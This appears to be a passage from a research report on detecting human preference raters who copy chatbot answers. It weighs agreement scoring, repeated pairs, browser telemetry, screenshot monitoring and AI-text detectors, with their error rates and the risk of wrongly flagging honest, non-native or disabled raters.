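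The most demanding assumptions concern the models. Catching every possible strategy, including forming a view and then blending it with a chatbot's, requires the developer's labels to capture nearly everything that the rater's model has in common with other raters' models and with the true answer. A weaker assumption is enough for raters who copy or guess on some pairs and answer honestly on the rest. This assumption is that, once the developer's label is known, two unaided labels still have more in common than two copied labels, or than a copied label and an unaided one.

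Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on two datasets of subjective judgments. In the first, five Mechanical Turk workers per comment had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. The second contains preference data on 10,461 pairs of model answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts recruited on Prolific. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral label each item three times, to stand in for the developer's model and two raters' chatbots.

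The demanding version failed because two runs of the same model still shared information after Zhang and colleagues accounted for a third run. The weaker version held on both datasets when the developer and the copiers used the same model, except for GPT-4 on the preference data. There, two GPT-4 labels shared more information than two human labels (0.256 against 0.225 on their measure). This exception is troubling because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models tested, and raters today have far stronger ones.

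Results were worse when the rater and the developer used different models. The copied labels then often had much more in common with human labels than random answers would. Before any conditioning, GPT-4's labels on the preference data predicted human choices better than one expert's labels predicted another's. A rater who copies a strong model could therefore score well if the developer's model is weaker. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models in 2026 share many of their errors, so the developer's choice among them may matter less now. However, the five models in this test all date from 2024 or earlier.

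### How well it found simulated copiers

No dataset records which raters cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated the cheaters. They replaced some real raters' labels with a model's labels, others' with random answers, and a third group's with the most common label 90% of the time. Each group made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. They then measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen simulated cheater. AUC is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test.

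The table gives the results on the preference data. Plain correlated agreement does not use a developer's model. The Dawid–Skene method estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together.

| Model the cheaters copied | Conditioned agreement | Plain correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
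| Mistral | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Phi | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Dawid–Skene matched or beat the conditioned method with the four weaker models, whose choices probably stood out from the human ones. The conditioned method helped most with GPT-4, where the older methods sometimes ranked cheaters above honest raters. Dawid–Skene's 10th-percentile AUC across trials was 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the conditioned method. When raters copied GPT-4 on the social media comments, the conditioned method's AUC was 0.85 for hateful, 0.94 for offensive and 0.91 for toxic labels.

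An AUC of 0.85 is less impressive when a developer has to decide which raters to remove. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of cheaters. If one rater in ten cheats, slightly more than half of the flagged raters would be honest.

The simulation was also an easier test than real rating work because each simulated copier used a model on every item, so the results do not cover raters who consult a chatbot only on difficult pairs. However, it may have made the method look less accurate than it is, because Zhang and colleagues had to treat all the original raters as honest, and some of them may have cheated. Some real raters scored below the average simulated cheater, perhaps because they had cheated or because they had been given unusually difficult items.

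Even with model labels for only half of the items, the method beat plain correlated agreement in every case but one. When a developer does not know which chatbots raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several models and keeping the lowest score. This worked when the copiers chose between two models and the developer had both. It is unclear whether it works when a rater uses a model that the developer left out.

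### Repeating the same pair

A developer can also show a rater some pairs twice and check whether the choices agree. Liu and colleagues recommend this over expert checks because each rater is compared only with themselves, so unusual taste is no disadvantage. In their model, the probability that the two labels agree is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully, and δ measures how often a careful rater's second label is no better than a guess. Someone who clicks at random agrees with themselves half the time. Under these assumptions, repeated pairs gave a more accurate verdict on a rater than any expert check over a wide range of sample sizes.

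The advantage depends on careful people being consistent, and Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 74% of those where they had first called one answer much better. If all ten were careful, δ was 0.64. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but other evidence also suggests that raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings, and found that when raters scored near-identical items, 20% of the pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

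Models are usually more consistent than human raters. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave model judges each pair in both orders. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave contradictory verdicts on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs, while human judges did so on up to a third. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89% of its verdicts on three criteria when the order changed. With the order unchanged and settings chosen to make the output repeatable, one judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) changed its verdict on only about 2.9% of items. Labels copied from a chatbot app would probably vary somewhat more, because its users have less control over those settings.

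A rater who copies a consistent model will therefore look more careful than an honest one. In Liu and colleagues' formula, 68% agreement gives η(1 − δ) = 0.36, and 89% gives 0.78. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks, but the direction is clear. Repeated pairs catch people who click at random, but they do little to detect someone who asks a model about one pair in five. That rater's self-agreement would be about 70% if their own views matched the model's on 70% of pairs.

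Removing inconsistent raters can even increase the share of raters who copy a model. If copiers make up 30% of a pool, and the check removes one in five honest raters but no copiers, the copiers' share rises to 35%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or giving less weight to labels that fail consistency tests, and treating those that pass as the most suitable for training. They acknowledge that these tests cannot detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the criterion. For the same reason, the tests would miss a rater who consistently copies a model.

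Repetition also takes money and the rater's time. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers, who averaged 10.4 minutes per difficult pair. At that pace, repeating 50 pairs would take a rater nearly nine hours. Raters on commercial projects probably work faster, but the developer pays for every repeated label and learns nothing new about the answers from most of them.

### Swapping the order

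Reversing the two answers when a pair is shown again adds a check for position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three models for this bias on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed it in 908 comparisons, and almost all of those with a clear lean favoured the second answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed it in only 142, with a much weaker lean. Reversing the order could therefore expose a rater who copies Claude Haiku 4.5's choices, but would rarely expose one who copies DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

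The direction of the position bias is not a reliable sign of model use either. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second answer in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the answer shown first won on 21 of 29 questions. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found a reversal within one experiment. In the cases where GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict when the two texts were swapped, it had favoured the first text 97% of the time on a collection of school reading passages and 3% of the time on a collection of student essays. A developer would have to run the rater's model on the project's own pairs to know which direction of bias to look for.

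The reversals also occur mostly on pairs where an honest person might hesitate. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 96% of the pairs that teachers had ranked furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest ones. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four model judges and found that, on pairs where swapping changed the verdict, the judges agreed with a reference label only 47–51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. People also favor certain positions. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one.

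Asking raters about an earlier choice is no more reliable. Wu had 50 people on Prolific compare AI answers, and on some trials the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected. They missed the switch on 91% of 200 such trials, and many explained why the rejected answer was better. Most of Wu's participants would have failed a check that flags raters as possible chatbot users when they cannot recognize or defend a choice made minutes earlier.

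## Recording typing, pasting and window changes

It is hard to tell from labels alone how a rater made them, so developers can also record what the rater does during the task, such as typing, pasting or leaving the window, and how long each item takes. A script in the task's web page can easily collect this data, called telemetry. Some vendors also require raters to install software that monitors the whole computer.

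### What a web page can record

A browser notifies the page each time someone presses or releases a key. Researchers can use these events and their times to calculate how long a person holds each key, how long they pause between keys and how often they use backspace. Rilla and colleagues provide sample code for this and say that unusually uniform typing may come from an automated tool. They also suggest comparing the number of key presses with the length of the finished text. For example, 15 key presses are too few to type a 200-word rationale.

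The page can log every copy, cut and paste, with the text involved. It can also track the mouse pointer, time each item and record when the rater switches to another tab or window. Rilla and colleagues' code ignores absences shorter than a second.

The script only receives data from the page it runs in. It can record that the rater left for 40 seconds, but not whether they opened a chatbot, a dictionary or their email. Taking a screenshot doesn't trigger a copy event, and using a phone or second computer triggers no events at all. Some browser extensions also enter text in a way that resembles ordinary typing.

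### Two rules for copying and pasting

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested these signals on 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025. Participants came from Prolific and Mechanical Turk and had approval ratings above 98%. They answered a survey about drones and privacy with both multiple-choice and open questions. The survey paid $1.25 for about five minutes, or $2.50 for a ten-minute version. The researchers disclosed in the consent form that they would record what participants typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse.

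Xu and Malkin counted someone as a model user if a model had helped with at least one open answer, whether it wrote the whole answer or only corrected the grammar. They read every response alongside its logs and then settled on two rules:

1. The participant copied text from the survey at least once and pasted text from elsewhere at least once, counting only passages of ten words or more.
2. The participant pasted at least once for each open question. This rule is meant for people who give the chatbot a screenshot and so never copy anything.

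A single copy or paste is weak evidence of model use, since 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at some point. The first rule does not flag people who copy a word to look it up, because they paste nothing from outside the survey, or people who reuse phrases from the survey itself. Xu and Malkin also flagged anyone who admitted at the end of the survey that they had used a model.

| Group | Platform | People | Suspected of using a model |
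|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey (baseline) | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Five-minute survey (baseline) | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five-minute survey with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five-minute survey with copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

The three Prolific groups had 50 people each, so 8%, 2% and 0% are four people, one and none. Chance could easily explain those differences, but not the gap between the two platforms. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of the 49 people in the baseline group also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together.

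### No ground truth

Nobody knows which of these people used a model. Xu and Malkin based the rules on patterns they found suspicious, and developed them on the same responses that they then counted. They had tried to collect verified examples in a pilot with 88 student volunteers, randomly assigned to use a model or not. But the students behaved differently from online participants. They didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some pasted in chatbot answers several paragraphs long without shortening them.

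The study therefore cannot measure the rules' sensitivity, but the Prolific results give a rough upper limit on their false-positive rate. The rules flagged five of the 150 people there, all of whom denied using a model. Even if all 150 worked unaided, the false-positive rate was only about 3% in this sample, and the true rate could be up to about 8% given the sample size. The Mechanical Turk results give no useful limit, because 41 of the 49 people there either were flagged by the rules or admitted using a model.

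Two researchers also judged by eye whether a model had written each participant's answers. The rules or an admission had already flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. This only partly supports the rules, because Xu and Malkin had read the answers before they settled on the rules.

Another weakness of the study is that any difference between suspected users and everyone else may really be a difference between Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Of the 46 suspected users in the four groups that could paste, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific.

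### Window changes, speed and open trap questions

Suspected users left the survey window significantly more often than others, as one would expect of people pasting in text from elsewhere. Xu and Malkin then tested window changes alone, flagging anyone who left at least as many times as there were open questions. The result matched the copy-paste rules and admissions for 79.9% of participants. This is only slightly more than the 76.9% that flagging nobody would have matched, because most participants were not suspects.

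The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of suspects found, was only .545 out of 1. The two published figures imply that the test flagged 24 of the 46 suspects and 18 of the other 153 people (12%). These counts treat the copy-paste rules as correct.

Speed was no better as a signal. Suspected users took longer than the others, with a median of 606.5 seconds against 372, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some reviewers on OpenAI projects look for very fast work, which this result does not support. The number of mouse clicks was almost identical in the two groups. Xu and Malkin also found nothing suspicious in keystroke timing.

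The survey included two open questions originally meant to test attention. The first was "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other participants did. Among the others, 19% chose a performer such as Taylor Swift, but only one suspected user did. The two groups' answers still overlapped a good deal, since 28.3% of suspected users and 39.9% of the others named a friend or relative.

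The second question asked for the shape of a red ball. Suspected users usually answered "sphere" or "spherical" (80.4%), while most of the others said "round" or "circle" (68.6%). Up to 48 of the others may have given the sphere answer, more than the 37 suspected users who did, so that answer alone doesn't justify removing anyone. Answer length separated the groups better, since 41.3% of suspected users wrote more than one word, compared with 5.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin recommend questions like these as a reason to read responses more closely, and their results don't support a stronger use.

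### Blocking paste and asking for unaided work

A page can also block copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin tried this on a new group of 51 people on Mechanical Turk, where their baseline had shown the most model use. Their rules for detecting model use from copying and pasting no longer worked, so they examined each response and its logs by hand and estimated that at least 27.5% had used a model. Part of the fall from 83.7% may come from this change of method. The share who admitted using a model fell much less, from 38.8% to 31.4%, although some of those people may have been clicking at random.

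Blocking paste also made some of the data worse. Xu and Malkin classed 29.4% of the responses as low quality, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Keystroke records were missing for 13.7% of participants in this group, who may have altered or disabled the page's script. No other group had missing records. Xu and Malkin advise against blocking paste for now. They suspect it would work better on other platforms, though it may be unnecessary there.

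Rilla and colleagues had more encouraging results on Prolific. In their pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In the main study they blocked both actions, and only 4.7% tried. But they also added CAPTCHA checks and a hidden trap question at the same time, so the block alone may not explain the drop. Several participants who passed every check still submitted identical nonsensical answers.

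Asking participants not to use AI takes less effort than blocking. Before the survey, one Prolific group saw a page explaining that the study needed "real opinions of real people" and asking them not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT or Grammarly. They then either agreed to work without AI or said that they could not guarantee it. The rules flagged none of them, compared with four in the baseline group. If the request had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time, before correcting for the study's many other comparisons. Xu and Malkin recommend the request anyway because it takes almost no effort and makes the researchers' expectations clear to honest participants.

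Paste logs can also reveal AI agents that paste their answers into the page. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, found this with one agent, but had no human participants to compare it with.

### Screenshots and desktop trackers

Vendors can monitor much more than researchers can, because raters on long contracts may have to install monitoring software. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the contractors who spoke to 404 Media, uses a desktop tool called Insightful. According to its contractor documentation, the tool logs active working time on each project and takes a few screenshots an hour while the contractor is working. Mercor says the monitoring is meant to confirm that paid hours reflect real work and that the work is the contractor's own.

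Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (January 2026) reports that one purpose of the software is to stop contractors using AI to critique AI. A Mercor spokeswoman said some had been caught doing so but gave no number, and it isn't clear whether the software, a reviewer or a colleague caught them.

Insightful advertises automatic "Red Flag" alerts, which notify Mercor's operations and compliance staff when a contractor's activity departs from set norms. This description comes from the seller and doesn't measure how well the alerts work. The alerts could also work poorly for rating. Reading two long answers involves little typing or clicking, so a norm based on activity might make a careful reader look idle.

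Unlike a page script, screenshots can show which other program is open. A few an hour are enough to catch regular chatbot use on the monitored computer. Suppose a rater judges six pairs an hour, keeps a chatbot on screen for 20 seconds each time, and the tool takes three screenshots an hour at random moments. Each screenshot has a 1 in 30 chance of showing the chatbot, so the chance that at least one shows it is about 10% in an hour and 87% over a 20-hour week. If the rater consulted the chatbot on only one pair in five, the weekly chance would be about 33%. Screenshots would not catch a rater who used a phone. A person or program also has to examine the images, and cannot tell from a chatbot window whether the rater asked for a verdict or for the meaning of a word.

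Xu and Malkin suggest two stricter measures but tested neither. Researchers could require a recording of the whole screen, though Xu and Malkin call this a last resort because it invades privacy and people can still get round it. Platforms could also provide a locked-down browser, like those used for remote exams, that stops the user from opening other programs or websites. Both measures would limit help on the rater's own computer but not on a second device.

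These tools invade the rater's privacy far more than a page script does, since screenshots can capture private messages or bank details as well as chatbots. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes algorithmic surveillance and harsh time limits that put some contractors on AI training projects under severe strain.

### When the rater only clicks

The copy-paste rules depend on open-ended answers, so they apply only to projects that collect written rationales. In those projects, they can show that a rationale probably came from outside the page, which is useful if the developer wants the rater's own words. They do not show whether the rater or a chatbot made the choice, because a rater who chooses alone and pastes in a rationale tidied by a chatbot leaves the same record as one who takes both the choice and the reasons from the chatbot.

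Xu and Malkin asked a simple multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly. Only 67.4% of suspected model users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used a model for the written answers but carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. The platform difference may also explain some of this gap. If raters did the same, their rationales would come from a model but their labels would be closer to random, and a developer who removed every response with a pasted rationale would remove more careless labels than copied ones.

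When raters don't write a rationale, the page still records copying, window changes, mouse activity and time. Copying both answers in full is a stronger sign of model use than copying a single word, but a rater may do it to run code or translate the answers. In the survey, the first rule protected such people because they didn't paste anything back. Raters who only click never paste, whether or not they used a model, so the absence of pasting no longer protects them.

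Window changes are even weaker evidence of model use in rating than in opinion surveys, because developers want raters to check facts such as a date or a drug dose, and doing so means leaving the page. At the survey's error rates, if one rater in ten used a model, only about a third of the people flagged for window changes would be model users. Fact-checking would lower that share.

Time per item may reveal raters who choose without reading, since nobody can read 300 words in three seconds. It is less useful for detecting raters who use a chatbot, because the suspected users in the survey were not faster. Mercor pays its contractors by the hour, so they have less to gain from finishing early. A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict can also wait before clicking.

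### How people read pairs of answers

Every unaided rater has to read the text, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded that reading during preference rating. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific and paid them $3 each for a tutorial and ten pairs. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Raters uncovered the text, all of which was blurred, by moving the mouse over it, so the pointer's path gave an approximate record of their reading.

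Even under close observation, these raters paused for at least 160 milliseconds on only 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. Some of this skipping is normal, since readers pass quickly over words such as "the". But the raters also skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected. A check that required raters to reach the end of both answers would therefore flag many ordinary readers.

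Raters reread a section in 54% of trials, most often in the answer they went on to choose. Pairs of raters who agreed were more likely to have reread a section, and read slightly faster, at 315 milliseconds a word against 338 for pairs who disagreed. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed more often. The share of words they read was not significantly related to agreement.

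De Langis and colleagues didn't test for model use, so their study describes ordinary reading but doesn't provide a detector. The 7% difference in reading speed between groups is also far too small to judge one person by. The clearest warning sign would be a rater who repeatedly chooses after uncovering almost none of the text. De Langis and colleagues discarded the 1.9% of trials in which raters had read less than a tenth of the words, and thought some of these were accidental clicks. A single such trial proves little, and a long run of them could equally come from a rater who guesses.

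Blurring might also prevent some copying, since a screenshot of the page would show mostly unreadable text, but de Langis and colleagues did not test this. A determined rater could still move the mouse over an answer without reading it. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, 20 people mentioned the mouse tracking, eight of them favourably and seven unfavourably because it slowed them down. De Langis and colleagues recommend raising pay to compensate.

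### Raters the logs can misjudge

Some honest raters leave the same traces as raters who use a chatbot. A rater who is more comfortable in another language may copy both answers into a translator, write the rationale there and paste the translation back, which satisfies Xu and Malkin's first rule. A rater who writes every rationale in a separate editor satisfies the second. Xu and Malkin think the second habit is uncommon, since browsers already check spelling, and suggest telling participants not to do it. They don't give a figure for how common it is. All their participants lived in the United States, so the low upper limit on false positives from Prolific may not hold for a multilingual rater pool.

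Raters with disabilities may be at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. Someone who uses a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, may hardly move the mouse, and someone who dictates may produce text with few or no key presses. On a blurred page that tracks reading through the mouse, a blind rater would appear to have read nothing. These are inferences from how the tools work. Neither Xu and Malkin nor Rilla and colleagues measured how often their checks flagged people who used assistive software or translators.

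The consequences of wrongly suspecting someone of using a model depend on who is checking. Xu and Malkin paid every participant, including those they suspected. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 researchers had seen answers they believed came from a model, and of these, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. A contractor removed from a rating project can lose most of their income. Velutharambath and colleagues warn against penalizing people based on signals this unreliable. Rilla and colleagues add that honest participants who are repeatedly misjudged may lose the motivation to give thoughtful answers.

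A developer could measure how often the rules wrongly flag raters before using the logs against anyone. It could ask raters who use translators, dictation, screen readers or outside editors to judge a few dozen pairs under supervision, without a chatbot, and count how many of these raters the rules flag. If the rules flagged none of 100 such raters, the true rate would probably be below 3%. To estimate the share of chatbot users the rules catch, the developer could ask a second group to use a chatbot on their own computers, in their usual surroundings, so that they behave more like real raters than the students in Xu and Malkin's pilot did.

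## AI-text detectors on written rationales

When a project collects written rationales, developers can examine the text itself as well as a log of how it was entered. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. They require no extra work from raters and can be run on old rationales that have no telemetry. Researchers have tested them on essays, reviews, news articles and survey answers, but apparently not on rationales from preference rating.

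### How detectors work

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so it can measure how predictable a text is. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities of a text's words and flags the text if this score, called the log-likelihood, is above a threshold. Binoculars, a free tool, compares how predictable a text is under two models. Neither method needs training on examples of human and machine writing.

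Trained classifiers learn to tell human text from machine text using labelled examples. Pangram trains its detector on human passages and on machine passages written to resemble them closely. Originality.ai also sells a trained classifier. Descriptions of GPTZero differ. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes it as relying on how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural network trained on human and machine text. Vendors can change their detectors without notice, so published error rates can go out of date.

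Watermark checks need the cooperation of the company that runs the chatbot. In one common design, the chatbot uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two lists before each word, then favours words from the "green" list. Anyone with the key can count the green words. If the green list holds half the vocabulary, and g of a text's n tokens (words or parts of words) are green, the test score is

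z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose 70% of a watermarked chatbot's tokens are green. A 40-token rationale would have about 28 green tokens and a score of 2.5, which unmarked text reaches about one time in 175. A 200-token text would score 5.7, which almost never happens by chance. But the test flags unmarked machine text no more often than human text, so it cannot detect raters whose chatbot has no watermark or one the developer cannot read.

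### Why short rationales are hard to classify

Rationales are much shorter than the texts that detectors usually handle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a public dataset in which raters had to justify each preference in one or two sentences. Their rationales averaged 215 characters, or roughly 36 words. Rationales in an earlier version without that limit averaged 483 characters, or about 80 words.

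Written rationales are also formulaic. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 90.1% of justifications mentioned qualities close to those in the rating guidelines, such as helpfulness, and only 5.9% mentioned style. A person and a chatbot applying the same guidelines may both write that the second answer is more accurate and complete.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, show how length affects the error rates. A likelihood score is an average over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more than one over many. If human text has the same average score at every length, a threshold set on texts of n₀ tokens has this false-positive rate on texts of n tokens:

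1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the cut-off that gives the intended rate at n₀. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens would flag 12.2% at 50 tokens.

Janga and Zhan then tested three free detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. They set Binoculars to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, and it flagged 16.7% at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. The log-likelihood detector scored short human texts as less predictable than long ones, so it wrongly flagged only 3.5% of them at 50 tokens, but it also missed most of the machine text.

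Using a separate threshold for each text length held the false-positive rate at about 5%, but the detectors still missed many machine-written texts. Binoculars, the best of the three, caught 22% of them at 50 tokens and 59% at 200. At 50 tokens, a single log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of encyclopedia passages but 0.8% of news passages, so a developer would have to set the threshold using rationales from raters known to work without language models.

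Trained classifiers can do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares commercial detectors on human texts written before 2020 and machine versions of the same texts. Pangram made almost no errors on the product reviews, which averaged about 80 words. It also did fairly well on passages under 50 words, while Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts that short. However, they chose the best threshold for each genre using the same texts on which they measured the errors, which understates the error rates of all the detectors.

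A detector's error rate can depend heavily on its threshold. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that a Kazakh classifier wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human-written excerpts at its default threshold. A threshold set on excerpts of that length cut this to 1.5% and still caught 79.4% of machine-written excerpts.

| Test | Text | Detector | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
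| Janga and Zhan | 50 tokens, about 38 words | Binoculars | 5% | 22% |
| Janga and Zhan | 200 tokens, about 150 words | Binoculars | 5% | 59% |
| *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* | 50 words, Kazakh | Trained classifier | 1.5% | 79% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Product reviews, about 80 words | GPTZero | 2.4% | 95–99.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Product reviews, about 80 words | Pangram | 0.5% | 99.5–100% |
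| Epoch AI | 500 words, machine text from simple prompts | Pangram | 0% | 100% |

According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero claims 99.76% accuracy with a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Independent tests mostly support such claims for long passages written entirely by one person or one model, but many rationales are short and mix human and model writing.

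### Edited and disguised text

Many people who use a model start from their own words. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 online study participants who used chatbots to polish their answers rather than create them.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on three surveys from before 2020. They had models answer some questions from scratch, rewrite some real answers for style, and imitate particular respondents across a whole survey. The best detector for each survey had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 on answers written from scratch and 0.64 to 0.74 on rewritten answers, where 0.5 is chance. Imitated respondents were the hardest to detect. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best detectors caught an average of 12% of them.

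Wang and colleagues caught more of them by looking at each respondent's answers together. Their method compares a respondent with as few as five known humans on four measures, including the length of the shortest answer and how much the lengths vary. The models' answers varied less in length than people's. At the same false-positive rate, the method caught 27.7%. A developer could make the same comparison, since a rater may write hundreds of rationales, but asking for one or two sentences would also make honest raters' answers more even in length.

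Some commercial detectors return a "mixed" verdict for text that is part human and part machine, which is what a human-written rationale polished by a model should get. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found "mixed" verdicts much less reliable than plain "AI" verdicts. GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave a false "AI" verdict on essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" verdicts as model use too made Pangram's false-positive rate much higher, and counting both "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's about tenfold.

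Detectors can disagree on real text even when they agree on test passages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero labelled 108 of them human, even with its "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. Nobody knows which detector was right on these, but they cannot both be nearly perfect on this kind of text.

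Detectors also miss more machine-written text when it has been disguised. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author's style, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught text that had been through software designed to hide machine writing, but the other detectors they tested were vulnerable to it. Velutharambath and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that nobody can yet reliably tell genuine crowd answers from model-assisted ones.

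### Raters writing in a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors labelled more than half of them AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the misjudged essays used more predictable language. The detectors flagged fewer of them after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

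That result describes the detectors of 2023, and it's unclear how far it applies to current ones. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software, responded that the gap between native and non-native writers was significant only in texts under 300 words. Nearly all rationales are that short, so the gap would matter for them even if Turnitin is right.

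Detectors may also score non-native writers higher because of their subject or the habits of their field. *Style as a Confound* (2026) therefore compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts, which keeps content and authorship constant. Janga and Zhan cite tests of this kind on 135,389 pairs of documents, in which the false-positive rates of 13 detectors on human text ranged from 0% to 100%.

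The best recent results do not establish that detectors are reliable on raters' rationales. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but those passages were about 500 words long and by well-known writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* gives anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake some autistic people's writing for AI. It also notes that detectors, unlike plagiarism checkers, cannot cite evidence. An accused rater therefore has nothing specific to rebut.

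### What a flag says about one rater

Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many raters if few of them use a model. Suppose that models wrote 10% of 1,000 rationales, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It would then flag about 80 model-written rationales and 45 human-written ones, so 36% of its flags would be wrong.

| Rationales | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
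|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If models wrote 100 of 1,000 rationales, and a detector flags 80 of those and 45 of the other 900, then 36% of its flags are false. If models wrote only 2% of the rationales, 75% of the flags would be false. With Binoculars' error rates at 50 tokens and the original 10%, about 68% would be false. If the first detector's false-positive rate on rationales were 0.5%, about 5% of its flags would be false.

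Counting flags across many rationales helps, but only to a limited extent, because a detector's false flags are not independent. An unaided rater would collect about five false flags in 100 rationales. If those flags were independent, the rater would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 12, while someone who had a model write one rationale in five would average 20. But a detector that mistakes a rater's style for a model's will do so repeatedly, so an honest rater with plain, repetitive English could easily collect 20 flags.

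Janga and Zhan recommend against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. Reviewers on some OpenAI projects are not allowed to use detectors.

### Correcting the share for a whole dataset

As with match rates against a reference model, a developer can estimate the share of model-written rationales without knowing which ones they are. If the detector's error rates are known, the true share follows from the flagged share:

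true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct 10%. A random sample of 2,000 rationales would give a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points, so the developer does not need to pay to check the whole dataset.

Mistakes about the error rates matter more. If the false-positive rate were really 8%, the true share would be 6%, and if it were 2%, the share would be 13%. These mistakes change the estimate far more when the detector is weak. Binoculars has a sensitivity of 22% at 50 tokens, so an error of one percentage point in its false-positive rate would move an estimate of 10% to about 4% or 15%.

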